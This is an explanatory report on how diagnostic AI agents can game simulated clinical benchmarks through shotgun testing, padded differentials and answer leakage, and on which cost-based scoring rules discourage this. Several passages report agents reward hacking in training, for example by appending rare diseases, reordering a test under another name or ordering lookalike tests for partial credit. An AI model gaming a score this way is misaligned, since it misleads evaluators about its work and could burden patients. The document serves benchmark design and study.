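# Shotgun testing and hedged differentials: how diagnostic agents can game clinical benchmarks, and which scoring rules stop it

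## How simulated diagnostic cases are run and scored

An interactive clinical benchmark tests how well an AI system diagnoses simulated patients. The system starts with a few sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests, and names a diagnosis when it is ready. A program or a physician decides whether the diagnosis matches the one on record. The headline score is usually the share of cases diagnosed correctly, and some benchmarks also report the cost of the tests. Most of the systems tested are large language models, and researchers use the scores to compare them with one another and with physicians.

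A system can get a high score without diagnosing well. It can order every available test, submit a list of diagnoses so long or so vague that something on it will match, or pick up the answer from the case text or the simulator. How well each method works depends on how the benchmark runs a case and what it gives points for.

### One case from start to finish

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), built at Microsoft AI from 304 consecutive cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal published these cases as teaching material between 2017 and 2025. They are hard; generalist physicians who took the same test got about a fifth of them right. The answers range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a tumour. No patient in the set turns out to be healthy,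 so the benchmark never penalises an agent for assuming that everyone has a disease.

Behind each simulated patient lies a case file, the full record including the reference diagnosis. The diagnostic agent, meaning the AI system under test, does not see this file. It deals with a gatekeeper, a language model that holds the file and answers the agent's requests. At each turn the agent may do one of three things:

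- ask questions about the patient's history or the findings of a physical examination;
- request diagnostic tests, which it has to name exactly ("CBC", a complete blood count, and not "blood work");
- give a final diagnosis, which it can do only once and which ends the case.

Nori and colleagues print one episode in full, using a case the journal published in June 2025. The agent is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's own system, in which a single language model simulates a panel of five doctors. It starts with only a short vignette, in which a 63-year-old woman has breathlessness and swelling, and doctors have found thickened soft tissue at the back of the abdomen, in the chest, and around the heart and blood vessels.

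MAI-DxO asked the gatekeeper fifteen questions in three batches of five. It learned that the breathlessness had developed over two months, that the patient was also unusually thirsty and urinating a lot, and that earlier scans showed thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta. The agent now had a differential, a ranked list of diagnoses that could explain the case. IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that scars organs, was first, followed by Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues, and then lymphoma.

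The agent then placed three inexpensive orders for blood tests. The IgG4 level came back normal, which counted against the leading diagnosis, and Erdheim-Chester disease moved to the top of the list. The agent next ordered a biopsy of the tissue around the kidney, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a particular gene mutation, and all three results fitted Erdheim-Chester disease. It gave that diagnosis, repeated it when its own software prompted it to reconsider, and was correct. The IgG4 level, the biopsy report and the X-ray findings were not in the published case. The gatekeeper had composed them to be consistent with it, which the transcript marks but the agent could not see.

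An agent's workup consists of all the questions, examinations and tests it requests in a case. When the agent commits to a diagnosis, a judge scores it on a five-point scale, and a score of four or five counts as correct. In SDBench, the judge is another language model with access to the case file. Separate software adds up the price of the tests and physician visits, and SDBench reports each agent's accuracy and average cost as separate figures. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) explains that the team measured cost to find out whether the models were reaching the right diagnosis simply by requesting excessive workups, which the accuracy figure alone cannot show.

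### Other benchmarks, and the older kind of test

Interactive benchmarks differ in details that matter for gaming. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024), introduced a year before SDBench, splits the gatekeeper's job between two language models, one that plays the patient and one that returns test results. The journal version (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) allows the agent 20 turns in most experiments, and ordering a test uses up a turn just as asking a question does. Tests have no price. The judge gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the agent's diagnosis and the reference are the same disease. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of many medical benchmarks, runs AgentClinic with the same turn limit by default and the same kind of yes-or-no judge.

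*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) presents VivaBench, a benchmark modelled on medical students' oral examinations. It draws on roughly a thousand published case reports and divides each case into two phases. In the first, the agent takes a history, examines the patient and gives a provisional diagnosis. In the second, it orders laboratory tests and scans and gives a final diagnosis. At both points it may name several diseases and attach a confidence to each. The results include top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first k entries of the differential, for every k from one to five. If the agent orders a scan that the case report does not mention, VivaBench reports it as unavailable, whereas SDBench's gatekeeper would generate a plausible result.

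Older benchmarks present the whole case at once. MedQA, a set of questions styled on medical licensing exams, gives the history, findings and test results in one passage and offers a choice of answers. Earlier work on the *New England Journal* cases likewise summarised each case in a single prompt and asked for up to ten diagnoses. Neither format lets an agent order tests, so it cannot order too many, but an agent asked for up to ten diagnoses can still pad the list.

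The older format leaves out evidence gathering, which models did badly for a while. Chiu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tried, ranked the right disease first in 69% of cases when it had the full information and in 35% when it had to ask for it. The gap has since narrowed, at least for strong models on easier material. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), which uses hospital admissions that fall into 19 diagnostic classes, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 88.7% with the full information and 87.9% when it had to gather it as an agent. A much smaller model, Qwen 3.5 2B, fell from 82.0% to 51.3%.

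### What counts as gaming the score

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of the term: behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward. Under the test in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), an action games the specification if it scores highly but the developers or users did not intend it.

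Reward hacking is closely related to specification gaming, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably. This report uses the narrower sense of reward hacking, which is specification gaming that a model learns in training, when the score is the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gave the first formal account. It distinguishes the true reward, which measures what the designers want, from a proxy, which is what they compute. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Diagnostic accuracy fails this condition if extra tests can make the right answer slightly more likely while causing the patient expense, discomfort or delay that outweighs the improvement.

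An agent can also reach the correct diagnosis without doing everything a case requires. *KlinikeBench* (2026) checks whether an agent found the disease and whether it asked the required questions and carried out the required clinical actions. Claude Opus 5, the best of 31 models, diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly but met all the requirements in only 29.4% of cases. These figures don't establish gaming, since a model may skip a required test by mistake, but they indicate that a correct diagnosis is weak evidence of a proper workup.

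Three exploits are specific to diagnostic agents. Shotgun testing is ordering tests without regard to whether their results could change the diagnosis. It works when the score counts only correct diagnoses, because the agent loses no points for useless tests. A hedged differential is a list of diagnoses that an agent lengthens or fills with vague entries to raise the chance of a match. It works when the judge gives credit for a match anywhere on the list or accepts a broad category in place of a specific disease. Answer leakage occurs when the agent gets the reference diagnosis from something other than clinical evidence. For instance, the published case may have been in the model's training text, or the gatekeeper's replies may reveal the answer.

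An agent can game a benchmark without intending to. Krakovna and colleagues trace such behaviour to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, and the only intent that matters in the two-part test is the developers'. A short script that orders every test on a menu has no aims, yet it can collect points that the benchmark's designers never meant to give. Researchers can therefore find out whether a rule is exploitable without settling whether a language model "knows" that it is exploiting it.

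### Where the pressure comes from

A score can shape an agent's behaviour in more than one way, and evidence from one setting does not carry over automatically to another.

In the simplest setting, researchers give a model instructions, run it on the cases and then score the results. The score cannot influence the run, so any gaming has to come from the instructions or from habits the model already has. For example, the basic prompt in SDBench tells the model to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis. It does not mention cost, so a model that orders many tests is arguably following its instructions.

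Habits that a model learned elsewhere may also matter. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran leading models through eight tasks with a built-in loophole, such as logging an invalid sale to meet a quota, and every model exploited the loophole at least some of the time in most of the tasks. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. None of the eight tasks was medical, so the result makes it plausible, but does not show, that a model could bring such habits to a clinical benchmark on which it has never trained.

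The pressure is greater when developers tune a scaffold, the prompts and software around a model, while watching its score. The model stays the same, but the developers keep the scaffold changes that raise the score. MAI-DxO is one such scaffold. Its team developed it on 248 of the SDBench cases and ran nothing on the 56 most recent ones until the design was final. Holding out cases helps guard against a design that fits only the development cases, but not against one that exploits the scoring rule, because the same rule scores the held-out cases and the exploit would work there too.

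Several groups now use reinforcement learning to train diagnostic agents directly on the score. The model attempts cases many times, and training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) describes an agent whose reward combines a correct diagnosis, relevant examinations and a small number of turns. *CDPR* (2026) rewards single steps by comparing the test the agent chose with simulated alternatives.

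The clearest reports of gaming come from training. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models appended rare diseases to every case to earn reward. The agent in *MedAction* (2026) sometimes ordered the same test again under a different name. In *Doctor-R1* (2025), part of the reward was for empathy, and the developers noticed early in training that the model had begun to repeat empathetic statements while conveying little information. They describe these instances as minor and found them by reading about 50 high-reward conversations a day.

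Arithmetic is enough to show what a scoring rule permits, but researchers need transcripts and training runs to find out what models do during evaluation and what they learn when the score is their reward. A rule may permit an exploit that no model has yet used.

### A worked example

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a single invented patient. Suppose that an agent has finished taking the history and that five diseases, A to E, remain possible. Exactly one of them is the reference diagnosis. Given the history, their probabilities are:

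| Disease | Probability after the history |
|---|---|
| A | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 |
| C | 0.15 |
| D | 0.10 |
| E | 0.05 |

An agent that stops at this point and names A has a 0.50 probability of being right. It can instead order a $400 scan, which may make A more or less probable, and then name the most probable disease. Averaged over the possible scan results, the probability of a correct diagnosis is 0.70. If the agent then orders every remaining test, for another $2,000, the probability rises to 0.75.

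| Workup after the history | Cost of tests | Chance of a correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | $0 | 0.50 |
| Scan only | $400 | 0.70 |
| Scan and every remaining test | $2,400 | 0.75 |

The agent decides how much testing to order and what answer to submit, and the best choice for each depends on the scoring rule.

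## Why ordering every test pays when only accuracy counts

If a benchmark counts only correct diagnoses, the agent in the five-disease example does best by ordering every test. It then has a 0.75 chance of being right, compared with 0.70 if it stops after the scan, and the extra $2,000 doesn't affect its score. In general, more test results never lower the expected accuracy of an agent that interprets them correctly, so a score that ignores the cost of tests gives the agent no reason to stop.

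### Free results never lower expected accuracy

The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Someone who can look at free evidence before choosing between actions never expects to do worse by looking, and expects to do better if at least one possible finding would change their choice.

Suppose the scan in the example is positive in every patient with disease A and negative in everyone else. The table below splits each disease's probability by the result the scan would give.

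| Disease | Scan positive | Scan negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| D | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| E | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An agent that skips the scan must give one answer for both columns, so it picks the row with the largest total and is right with probability 0.50. An agent that orders the scan can pick the largest entry in each column. It names A after a positive result and B after a negative one, and is right with probability 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70. The scan can't push this figure below 0.50, because the agent could always ignore the result and name A anyway. In symbols, with d for a disease and x for a test result:

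Σₓ max P(d, x) ≥ max P(d)

Each maximum runs over the diseases. The left side is expected accuracy with the test, and the right side is expected accuracy without it. The two sides are equal when the same disease is the best answer after every possible result.

The same argument applies to each further test, so ordering every available test is always among the best policies under an accuracy-only score. This policy is also easy to follow, since the agent never has to work out which tests matter.

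In the example, the tests after the scan are wasted on patients whose scan is positive. The agent already knows that these patients have A, and no further test can change its answer. After a negative scan, B is the best guess with a probability of 0.40, and the remaining tests raise the chance of a correct answer to 0.50. An agent that ordered the remaining tests only after a negative scan would have the same 0.75 accuracy as one that ordered every test for everyone, at an average cost of $1,400 instead of $2,400. If only accuracy counted, both agents would get the same score.

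Good's theorem holds on average over patients, so a test result can still mislead in an individual case. It assumes that tests are free in every respect, which isn't quite true in AgentClinic, where each test uses up a turn. It also assumes that the agent draws the right conclusions from what it sees, and some language models fail badly at this.

### What the simulated patient leaves out

Outside a simulation, extra tests take time. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, point out that SDBench implicitly assumes a stable patient, no penalty for delay, and test results that are always ready by the next turn. They give the example of a patient with an epidural hematoma, a bleed inside the skull that is likely to need rapid surgery. A doctor would be ill advised to wait half an hour for a heart ultrasound, but in SDBench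 the ultrasound would only add to the bill. *Asclepius* (2026) likewise describes MAI-DxO, AgentClinic and similar systems as "single-patient and untimed".

Some tests also harm patients. A biopsy can cause bleeding, and a CT scan exposes them to radiation. Nori and colleagues use price as a rough proxy for such burdens, but acknowledge that an agent used in practice would have to weigh invasiveness, discomfort and waiting times separately.

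False positives are a less obvious drawback of ordering many tests. A test with 95% specificity comes back positive in 5% of people who don't have the disease. If a healthy person takes twenty such tests, and the tests are independent, the chance that all twenty are negative is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. Real tests are rarely independent, so the exact figure would differ, but a doctor who orders a long list of tests for a healthy person should expect at least one abnormal result.

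A positive result also means less when there was little reason to order the test. Suppose a test detects every case of a disease, again with 95% specificity, and one patient in a thousand has the disease. Among a thousand patients there will be one true positive and about fifty false ones, so a patient who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having the disease. If the doctor had good reason to put the probability at 20% before the test, the same result would raise it to 83%.

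This is consistent with Good's result, because an ideal reasoner knows how often a test is wrong and discounts a weak positive accordingly. But the patient may still need follow-up procedures to confirm or rule out the finding, and a reasoner who takes positives at face value will make more mistakes as the number of tests grows.

Agents avoid most of this with simulated patients. When the SDBench gatekeeper composes a test result, the result only has to fit the rest of the case. That requirement doesn't ensure a realistic rate of false alarms, and there may be none at all. Chiu and colleagues explain that VivaBench fills in missing standard laboratory values as normal, and the simulator in *MedAction* reports undocumented tests as unavailable. An irrelevant test is therefore less likely to mislead an agent than it would be in a hospital. Nori and colleagues also could not measure false-positive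 rates, because SDBench has no healthy patients.

### What models order in practice

SDBench provides the best-known figures on testing and accuracy. Nori and colleagues ran each language model with the benchmark's basic prompt. They also recruited 21 physicians with a median of 12 years' experience, 17 in primary care and four working as hospital generalists. The physicians used the same gatekeeper with no limit on time or tests, but could not use search engines or language models. The table shows the physicians alongside OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, and the older GPT-4o.

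| | Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| GPT-4o | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| Physicians | 56 most recent | 19.9% | $2,963 |

Accuracy tended to rise with cost across the models, especially among reasoning models. The cheapest good performers got 30% to 50% of cases right with little testing, and the best got 70% to 79% right at $4,000 to $7,900 per case. Nori and colleagues attribute this partly to skill. In their view, stronger models detect when a case is complicated, generate more candidate diagnoses, and order the tests needed to confirm or exclude them, while weaker models spend less because they never generate the correct one.

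But they also concluded that the baseline "seemed to lack a theory of information value". In the cases they read, o3 ordered tests that were reasonable given its current list of diagnoses, without comparing how much each would reduce its uncertainty per dollar. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. The model settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG among other tests, spent $3,431 and gave the wrong diagnosis. Asking the patient a question would have cost much less. The same model running inside MAI-DxO reached 81.9% accuracy at $4,735, so much of the baseline's spending was avoidable.

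These models date from 2025 or earlier, but later work has found a similar pattern. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models that could request one piece of clinical information per turn. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 68.1%, on a measure that combined diagnosis, differential reasoning and treatment. Models that obtained a larger share of the available information tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. As in SDBench, this compares different models, and a better model may both request more information and use it better.

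*MedAction* gives a more direct hint that a strong model orders tests broadly. On its 300 rare-disease cases, GPT-5.4 made the most correct diagnoses, 82%, but had the lowest test precision of all the models, 0.42. Precision is the share of ordered tests that appear in the published case report. The tests that don't appear weren't necessarily pointless, because case reports leave out many sensible routine tests.

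To judge whether tests were redundant, someone has to read the workups. *MedAction* gave one experienced clinician 300 of them, from three models on the same 100 cases, without revealing which model produced each one.

| Model | Redundant tests | Appropriate tests | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| II-Medical-8B, a small medical model | 49.1% | 39.9% | 44% |
| o3-mini | 35.8% | 48.3% | 59% |
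| MedAction-SFT, II-Medical-8B after further training | 18.4% | 66.5% | 66% |

Redundant tests were clearly common, even if the exact percentages depend on one person's judgement. However, the model that ordered the most redundant tests was also the least accurate. If it had been exploiting an accuracy-only score, the extra tests should have improved its accuracy. Poor judgement about what to order is a simpler explanation.

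Meincke and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro spent more on tests than a physician did but ran them in a sensible order. They connected the model to BodyInteract, a commercial training simulator in which the patient's condition changes in real time, and ran it 60 times on each case. In the two emergency cases that an emergency physician also completed, the model spent an average of $660 on tests and the physician spent $346. The researchers also asked the model at intervals, through a separate channel, how probable it considered each of four diagnoses. In runs long enough to compare, the probability it gave the true diagnosis shifted by 14.9 percentage points per step early on and by 6.2 points at steps six and seven. The model did its most informative testing first and kept testing after the benefit had shrunk, roughly as one would expect of a competent agent that pays nothing for tests.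 The spending comparison rests on a single expert and approximate prices.

The clearest case of an agent ignoring the patient comes from an extension to *MedAction*, in which the developers trained Qwen3.5-27B by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it mostly for correct diagnoses, with a smaller bonus for ordering tests documented in the case report. The model settled into a few fixed routines and ordered the same common panels whatever the patient's symptoms were. Adding a small entropy regularisation term to the training objective, which keeps the model's choices varied, prevented this. The developers added the finding after peer review and give no figures for it.

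This fits the definition of shotgun testing, although the agent could not order everything, because it was limited to one test per turn for at most eight turns. It learned a short routine that it used regardless of the patient. The cause is uncertain. Models trained by reinforcement learning often settle on a narrow set of actions, and the bonus for documented tests may have favoured common panels whatever their diagnostic value.

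In other runs, the developers gave partial credit for tests that resembled the documented ones. The model learned to order tests with similar descriptions that answered different diagnostic questions, which raised its reward without improving its diagnoses. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, but it exploited the bonus for tests, which a score based on accuracy alone would not include.

### Models that order too little or use results badly

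Many models order too few tests. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, built a simulation from the records of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain, each of whom had appendicitis, pancreatitis or one of two other common conditions. They tested versions of Llama 2 because the rules on the patient data prohibited sending it to companies such as OpenAI. None of the models consistently ordered the laboratory tests that guidelines call for. One requested pancreatic enzyme tests for only 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis, and another requested a physical examination in only 63.9% of cases.

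More information could also make these models less accurate. Hager and colleagues gave them either the full set of results or the patient's history plus a single type of examination, and they usually did best with the single examination. Compared with the full set, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy rose by 21.6 percentage points on pancreatitis with only the laboratory results, and by 18.5 points on cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, with only the imaging reports. An ideal reasoner could never benefit from losing information, but these models often could not tell whether a laboratory value was high or low even with the normal range printed beside it. Ordering every test would be a bad strategy for such an agent even when tests carry no penalty.

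Stronger models seem better able to cope with a full record. All six models that Chiu and colleagues tested in 2025 did better with complete information than with what they had gathered themselves, and in the later MIMIC-Note-Extract results Gemini 3.5 Flash did about equally well either way. These findings only partly answer Hager and colleagues, whose models also did better with the full record than when gathering information themselves. Those models did worse with the full record in a different comparison, against a single well-chosen examination.

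Models newer than Llama 2 still order too few tests. Chiu and colleagues used a language model to sort failed cases by cause, and it attributed 291 to premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too soon) and another 90 to inadequate investigations. They also saw models order obscure tests, including genetic ones, but did not count how often. On their benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick made 3.5 requests for investigations per case and DeepSeek-R1 made 1.5, but both ranked the right disease first in 23% of cases. Claude Opus 5's incomplete workups on KlinikeBench suggest that even a strong model from 2026 can leave out steps that a case calls for.

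An accuracy-only score therefore allows shotgun testing but doesn't reliably produce it. An agent benefits from extra tests only if it can interpret the results well enough and keeps ordering tests after it has a plausible diagnosis.

### The same problem in medical examinations

Medical examiners faced a related problem with human candidates decades ago. From the 1960s, the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States and other bodies used patient management problems, which simulated a case on paper. The candidate read an opening scene and chose from a long list of questions, examinations and tests. Each choice revealed its result. Candidates earned points for choices that an expert panel considered useful and lost points for harmful ones, but they typically lost few or no points for unnecessary, harmless choices.

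Under this scoring, thorough candidates did better than efficient ones. An experienced doctor who recognised the disease early and went straight to the decisive test missed the points for the other useful items, and could score no higher than a less experienced candidate who worked through the list. The printed list also encouraged candidates to ask for more than they otherwise would. Geoffrey Norman and John Feightner reported in 1981 that candidates gathered more information on paper than from an actor playing the patient. Examining boards later moved away from the format, partly because of its scoring and partly because a candidate's result on one case poorly predicted their result on the next.

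Patient management problems gave points for ordering tests, whereas an accuracy-only benchmark rewards tests only through the final diagnosis. Their closest modern equivalent is a training reward for ordering the same tests as a case report. *MedAction* objects to the plain version of that reward on similar grounds. A case report can include redundant tests, or tests that doctors ordered to manage treatment, and an agent rewarded for matching the report learns to order those too. *MedAction* therefore gives credit for a documented test only if the agent's leading diagnosis does not move further from the correct one after the result comes in.

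### Telling shotgun testing from a justified broad workup

The number of tests an agent orders is a poor guide to whether it is testing indiscriminately. SDBench cases are difficult, and some need a biopsy, several scans and a genetic test to confirm the diagnosis. A better guide is whether the agent had a reason to order each test, given what it knew at the time.

In the five-disease example, this is easy to check. Ordering the remaining tests is reasonable after a negative scan, because they could change the diagnosis, but not after a positive one. In a realistic case, a researcher has to ask what results were possible and whether any of them would have led to a different answer. The actual result can't settle this, because a well-chosen test may come back normal. With the final reward design in *MedAction*, about 60% of the trained agent's tests moved its leading diagnosis neither closer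 to the truth nor further from it. Some of those tests were probably useless, and others may have confirmed a diagnosis that was already correct.

A test can also be worth ordering when it is unlikely to change the most probable diagnosis. Disease E has a probability of only 0.05 in the example, but if it kills within a day and has a simple treatment, a good doctor would want to rule it out. A score based only on the accuracy of the final diagnosis gives no extra credit for ruling it out. A reviewer who counts a test as wasteful whenever it doesn't change the leading diagnosis would make a similar mistake.

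Comparing workups across patients can provide better evidence. An agent that orders the same tests for chest pain and for a swollen knee is not responding to the patient, and *MedAction* identified generic panels this way. Researchers can also check whether the agent changes course or stops when a result settles the question. They can also remove one test result from a finished case and have the same model diagnose it again. If removing a test hardly ever changes the answer, and the test did not serve to rule out something dangerous, the agent was probably ordering it out of habit.

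The correlation between cost and accuracy in SDBench can't replace such checks. The models differ in medical knowledge and reasoning as well as in how much they order, and any of these differences could explain why the expensive ones did better. Physicians who spent more also tended to be more accurate, although the link was weaker. GPT-4o was more than twice as accurate as the physicians at a slightly lower average cost, so spending alone doesn't determine the score. The basic prompt never mentioned cost, so o3's long workups may simply reflect its instructions. To show that the scoring rule itself causes the extra testing, researchers would have to keep the model and the cases the same, change only the penalty for each test, and see whether the model orders fewer.

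## Charging for tests and limiting the workup

Benchmark designers discourage needless testing in four main ways. They report the cost of tests beside accuracy, subtract the cost from the score, cap what an agent may order, or compare its orders with a reference workup. Any of these can make the extra $2,000 of tests in the five-disease example count against the agent, but the agent's best policy depends on which method is used, and each method allows some orders without penalty.

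### Reporting cost beside accuracy

SDBench calculates the price of every workup. Agents order tests in ordinary language, so a language model translates each order into the billing codes that American hospitals use. Software then looks up the codes in a price list that a large US health system published in 2023. Nori and colleagues matched more than 98% of the requested tests to a code and had a language model estimate the price of the rest. The list leaves out expenses such as the patient's travel, but the same prices apply to every agent.

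SDBench charges $300 per visit for questions and physical examinations, however many there are, and a visit ends when the agent orders a test. In the Erdheim-Chester case, MAI-DxO asked its fifteen questions before it ordered anything, so under this rule they cost $300 in total. An agent that goes back to questioning after each test pays the fee again, so the cheapest approach is to ask everything that could matter before the first test.

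This loophole is fairly harmless, because questions cost little in real medicine too and can replace a test. When a patient had drunk hand sanitizer, MAI-DxO asked about it before ordering any tests, confirmed the answer with a toxic alcohol panel, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The basic o3 model spent more than four times as much and got the diagnosis wrong. But a real patient would not sit through two hundred questions, and the cost figure is the same whether an agent asks three good questions or reads out a checklist.

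The team ran MAI-DxO in five versions that allow different amounts of testing. One version diagnoses from the opening vignette alone, and another can ask questions but not order tests. The budgeted version tracks the running cost and lets the simulated doctors cancel a test after they see its estimated price. The unconstrained version has no budget, although one of its simulated doctors still argues against expensive tests of little value. The ensemble runs several unconstrained panels on the same case and selects the best of their diagnoses. Its cost includes the tests ordered by every panel, adjusted for duplicates.

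| System (all use o3) | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with the basic prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, budgeted | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO, unconstrained | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

A graph of such results shows an accuracy-cost frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both measures. The basic o3 is not on the frontier because all three versions of MAI-DxO in the table are cheaper and more accurate. This comparison exposes wasteful testing without requiring anyone to put a value on a correct diagnosis. It also suggests that an agent can respond to prices when shown them, since the budgeted version spent about half as much as the unconstrained one and lost only two percentage points of accuracy, or about six of the 304 cases.

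Readers, however, have to weigh the two figures themselves, and they can easily combine numbers from different rows. The 20% saving over physicians that Nori and colleagues report is for the budgeted version, while the 85.5% accuracy is for the ensemble, which costs more than twice as much as the physicians did. A developer who cares only about accuracy also has an incentive to order more tests.

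### Subtracting cost from the score

A benchmark can instead combine accuracy and cost in a single number, but its designers then have to choose an exchange rate. Let V be the value of a correct diagnosis in dollars. The score is

score = accuracy − cost / V

The table applies this formula to the five-disease example, and includes the agent that orders the remaining tests only after a negative scan.

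| Workup | Accuracy | Average cost | Score if V = $10,000 | Score if V = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.50 | $0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Scan only | 0.70 | $400 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Scan, then the rest if it is negative | 0.75 | $1,400 | 0.61 | −0.65 |
| Scan and every remaining test | 0.75 | $2,400 | 0.51 | −1.65 |

Charging too much for tests, relative to the value of a correct diagnosis, rewards guessing. If a correct diagnosis is worth $10,000, the agent scores best by ordering the scan and stopping. If it is worth $1,000, the agent scores best by ordering no tests and diagnosing every patient with disease A, even though this is wrong half the time.

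The general rule follows from the formula. Suppose a test costs c and raises the probability of a correct diagnosis by g. Ordering it changes the expected score by g − c/V, so the agent should order the test when

g > c / V

The right-hand side is the test's weighted cost. The scan raises accuracy by 0.20 for $400, so it is worth ordering if V is above $2,000. After a negative scan, the remaining tests raise accuracy from 0.40 to 0.50 for $2,000, so they are worth ordering only if V is above $20,000. After a positive scan they add nothing, so they are never worth ordering. Even a small cost penalty therefore favours the selective agent over one that orders every test for every patient.

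The gain g has to include the value of any later tests that a result makes possible. An X-ray may not change the diagnosis by itself but may show a surgeon where to take a biopsy. An agent that considers only the immediate effect of each test will sometimes stop too early.

Doctors face a similar decision about treatment, which Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer analysed in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). In their model, a doctor who suspects a disease can treat it, withhold treatment, or test first. Let p be the probability of the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and R the harm of treating someone who doesn't. If no test is available, the doctor should treat if p is above R / (B + R). If the benefit is ten times the harm, that threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

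A test replaces this single threshold with two. Let s be the share of people with the disease who test positive, f the share of people without it who test positive, and t the burden of the test itself. The doctor should test if p lies between

(fR + t) / (fR + sB) and ((1 − f)R − t) / ((1 − f)R + (1 − s)B)

With B = 10, R = 1, s = 0.9, f = 0.1 and t = 0.1, the two thresholds are about 2% and 42%. Below 2%, the disease is too unlikely to justify the test. Above 42%, the doctor should treat without testing, because the result would improve the decision too rarely to justify the burden.

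The benchmark rule has the same logic, but Pauker and Kassirer measured a test's value by what happens to the patient. A score with a single V treats all diagnoses as equally valuable. In the example, a test that detects only disease E would raise accuracy from 0.50 to 0.55. At V = $10,000, this gain is worth $500, so under this score an agent should refuse the test if it costs $600, even if E is quickly fatal and easy to treat.

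The rule also applies to published results. Moving from the budgeted version of MAI-DxO to the ensemble costs about $4,800 more per case and adds 5.6 percentage points of accuracy, or roughly $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. The ensemble therefore scores higher than the budgeted version only when V is above that amount. The unconstrained version is on the frontier, but it is not the best of the three at any V. The differences amount to only a few cases, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a combined score can clearly produce a different ranking from an accuracy table.

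### What happens when cost is part of the training signal

*CDPR* subtracts cost while training an agent. It scores a simulated course of testing with the utility

U = correct − 0.05 × tests − 0.02 × cost − 0.10 × unavailable requests

where "correct" is 1 for the right diagnosis and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises the agent for requesting a test that the patient's record doesn't contain.

Training uses U to reward individual actions during a case. The software finds points where repeatedly sampling the model gives different next steps. At each point, it takes up to four likely actions, simulates four short continuations of each, and averages their utility. An action earns a bonus if it leads to higher utility than the average alternative. A separate reward for the final diagnosis depends only on whether it is correct.

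The developers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 23,377 hospital cases and tested it on 750 others. They then repeated the training with parts of the reward removed.

| Training reward | Correct diagnoses | Tests per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 53.1% | 2.10 | $36.65 |
| No deduction for price | 52.1% | 2.20 | $79.20 |
| No deduction per test | 51.9% | 4.10 | $78.40 |
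| No deduction for unavailable tests | 50.6% | 4.85 | $62.50 |
| Final diagnosis only | 47.3% | 2.55 | $52.30 |

These runs come close to the controlled comparison that SDBench lacks. Removing the deduction per test nearly doubles the number of tests. Removing the deduction for price leaves the number almost unchanged but more than doubles the cost, so the agent must be choosing more expensive tests. The accuracy differences between the first three rows are small enough to be due to chance.

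The agent trained only on the final diagnosis ordered between two and three tests per case, so an accuracy-only reward need not lead to shotgun testing, even in training. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the agent to be efficient and not to over-investigate. Besides penalizing tests, the full reward gave the model feedback on which individual choices had worked well, which probably explains why accuracy went up while testing went down.

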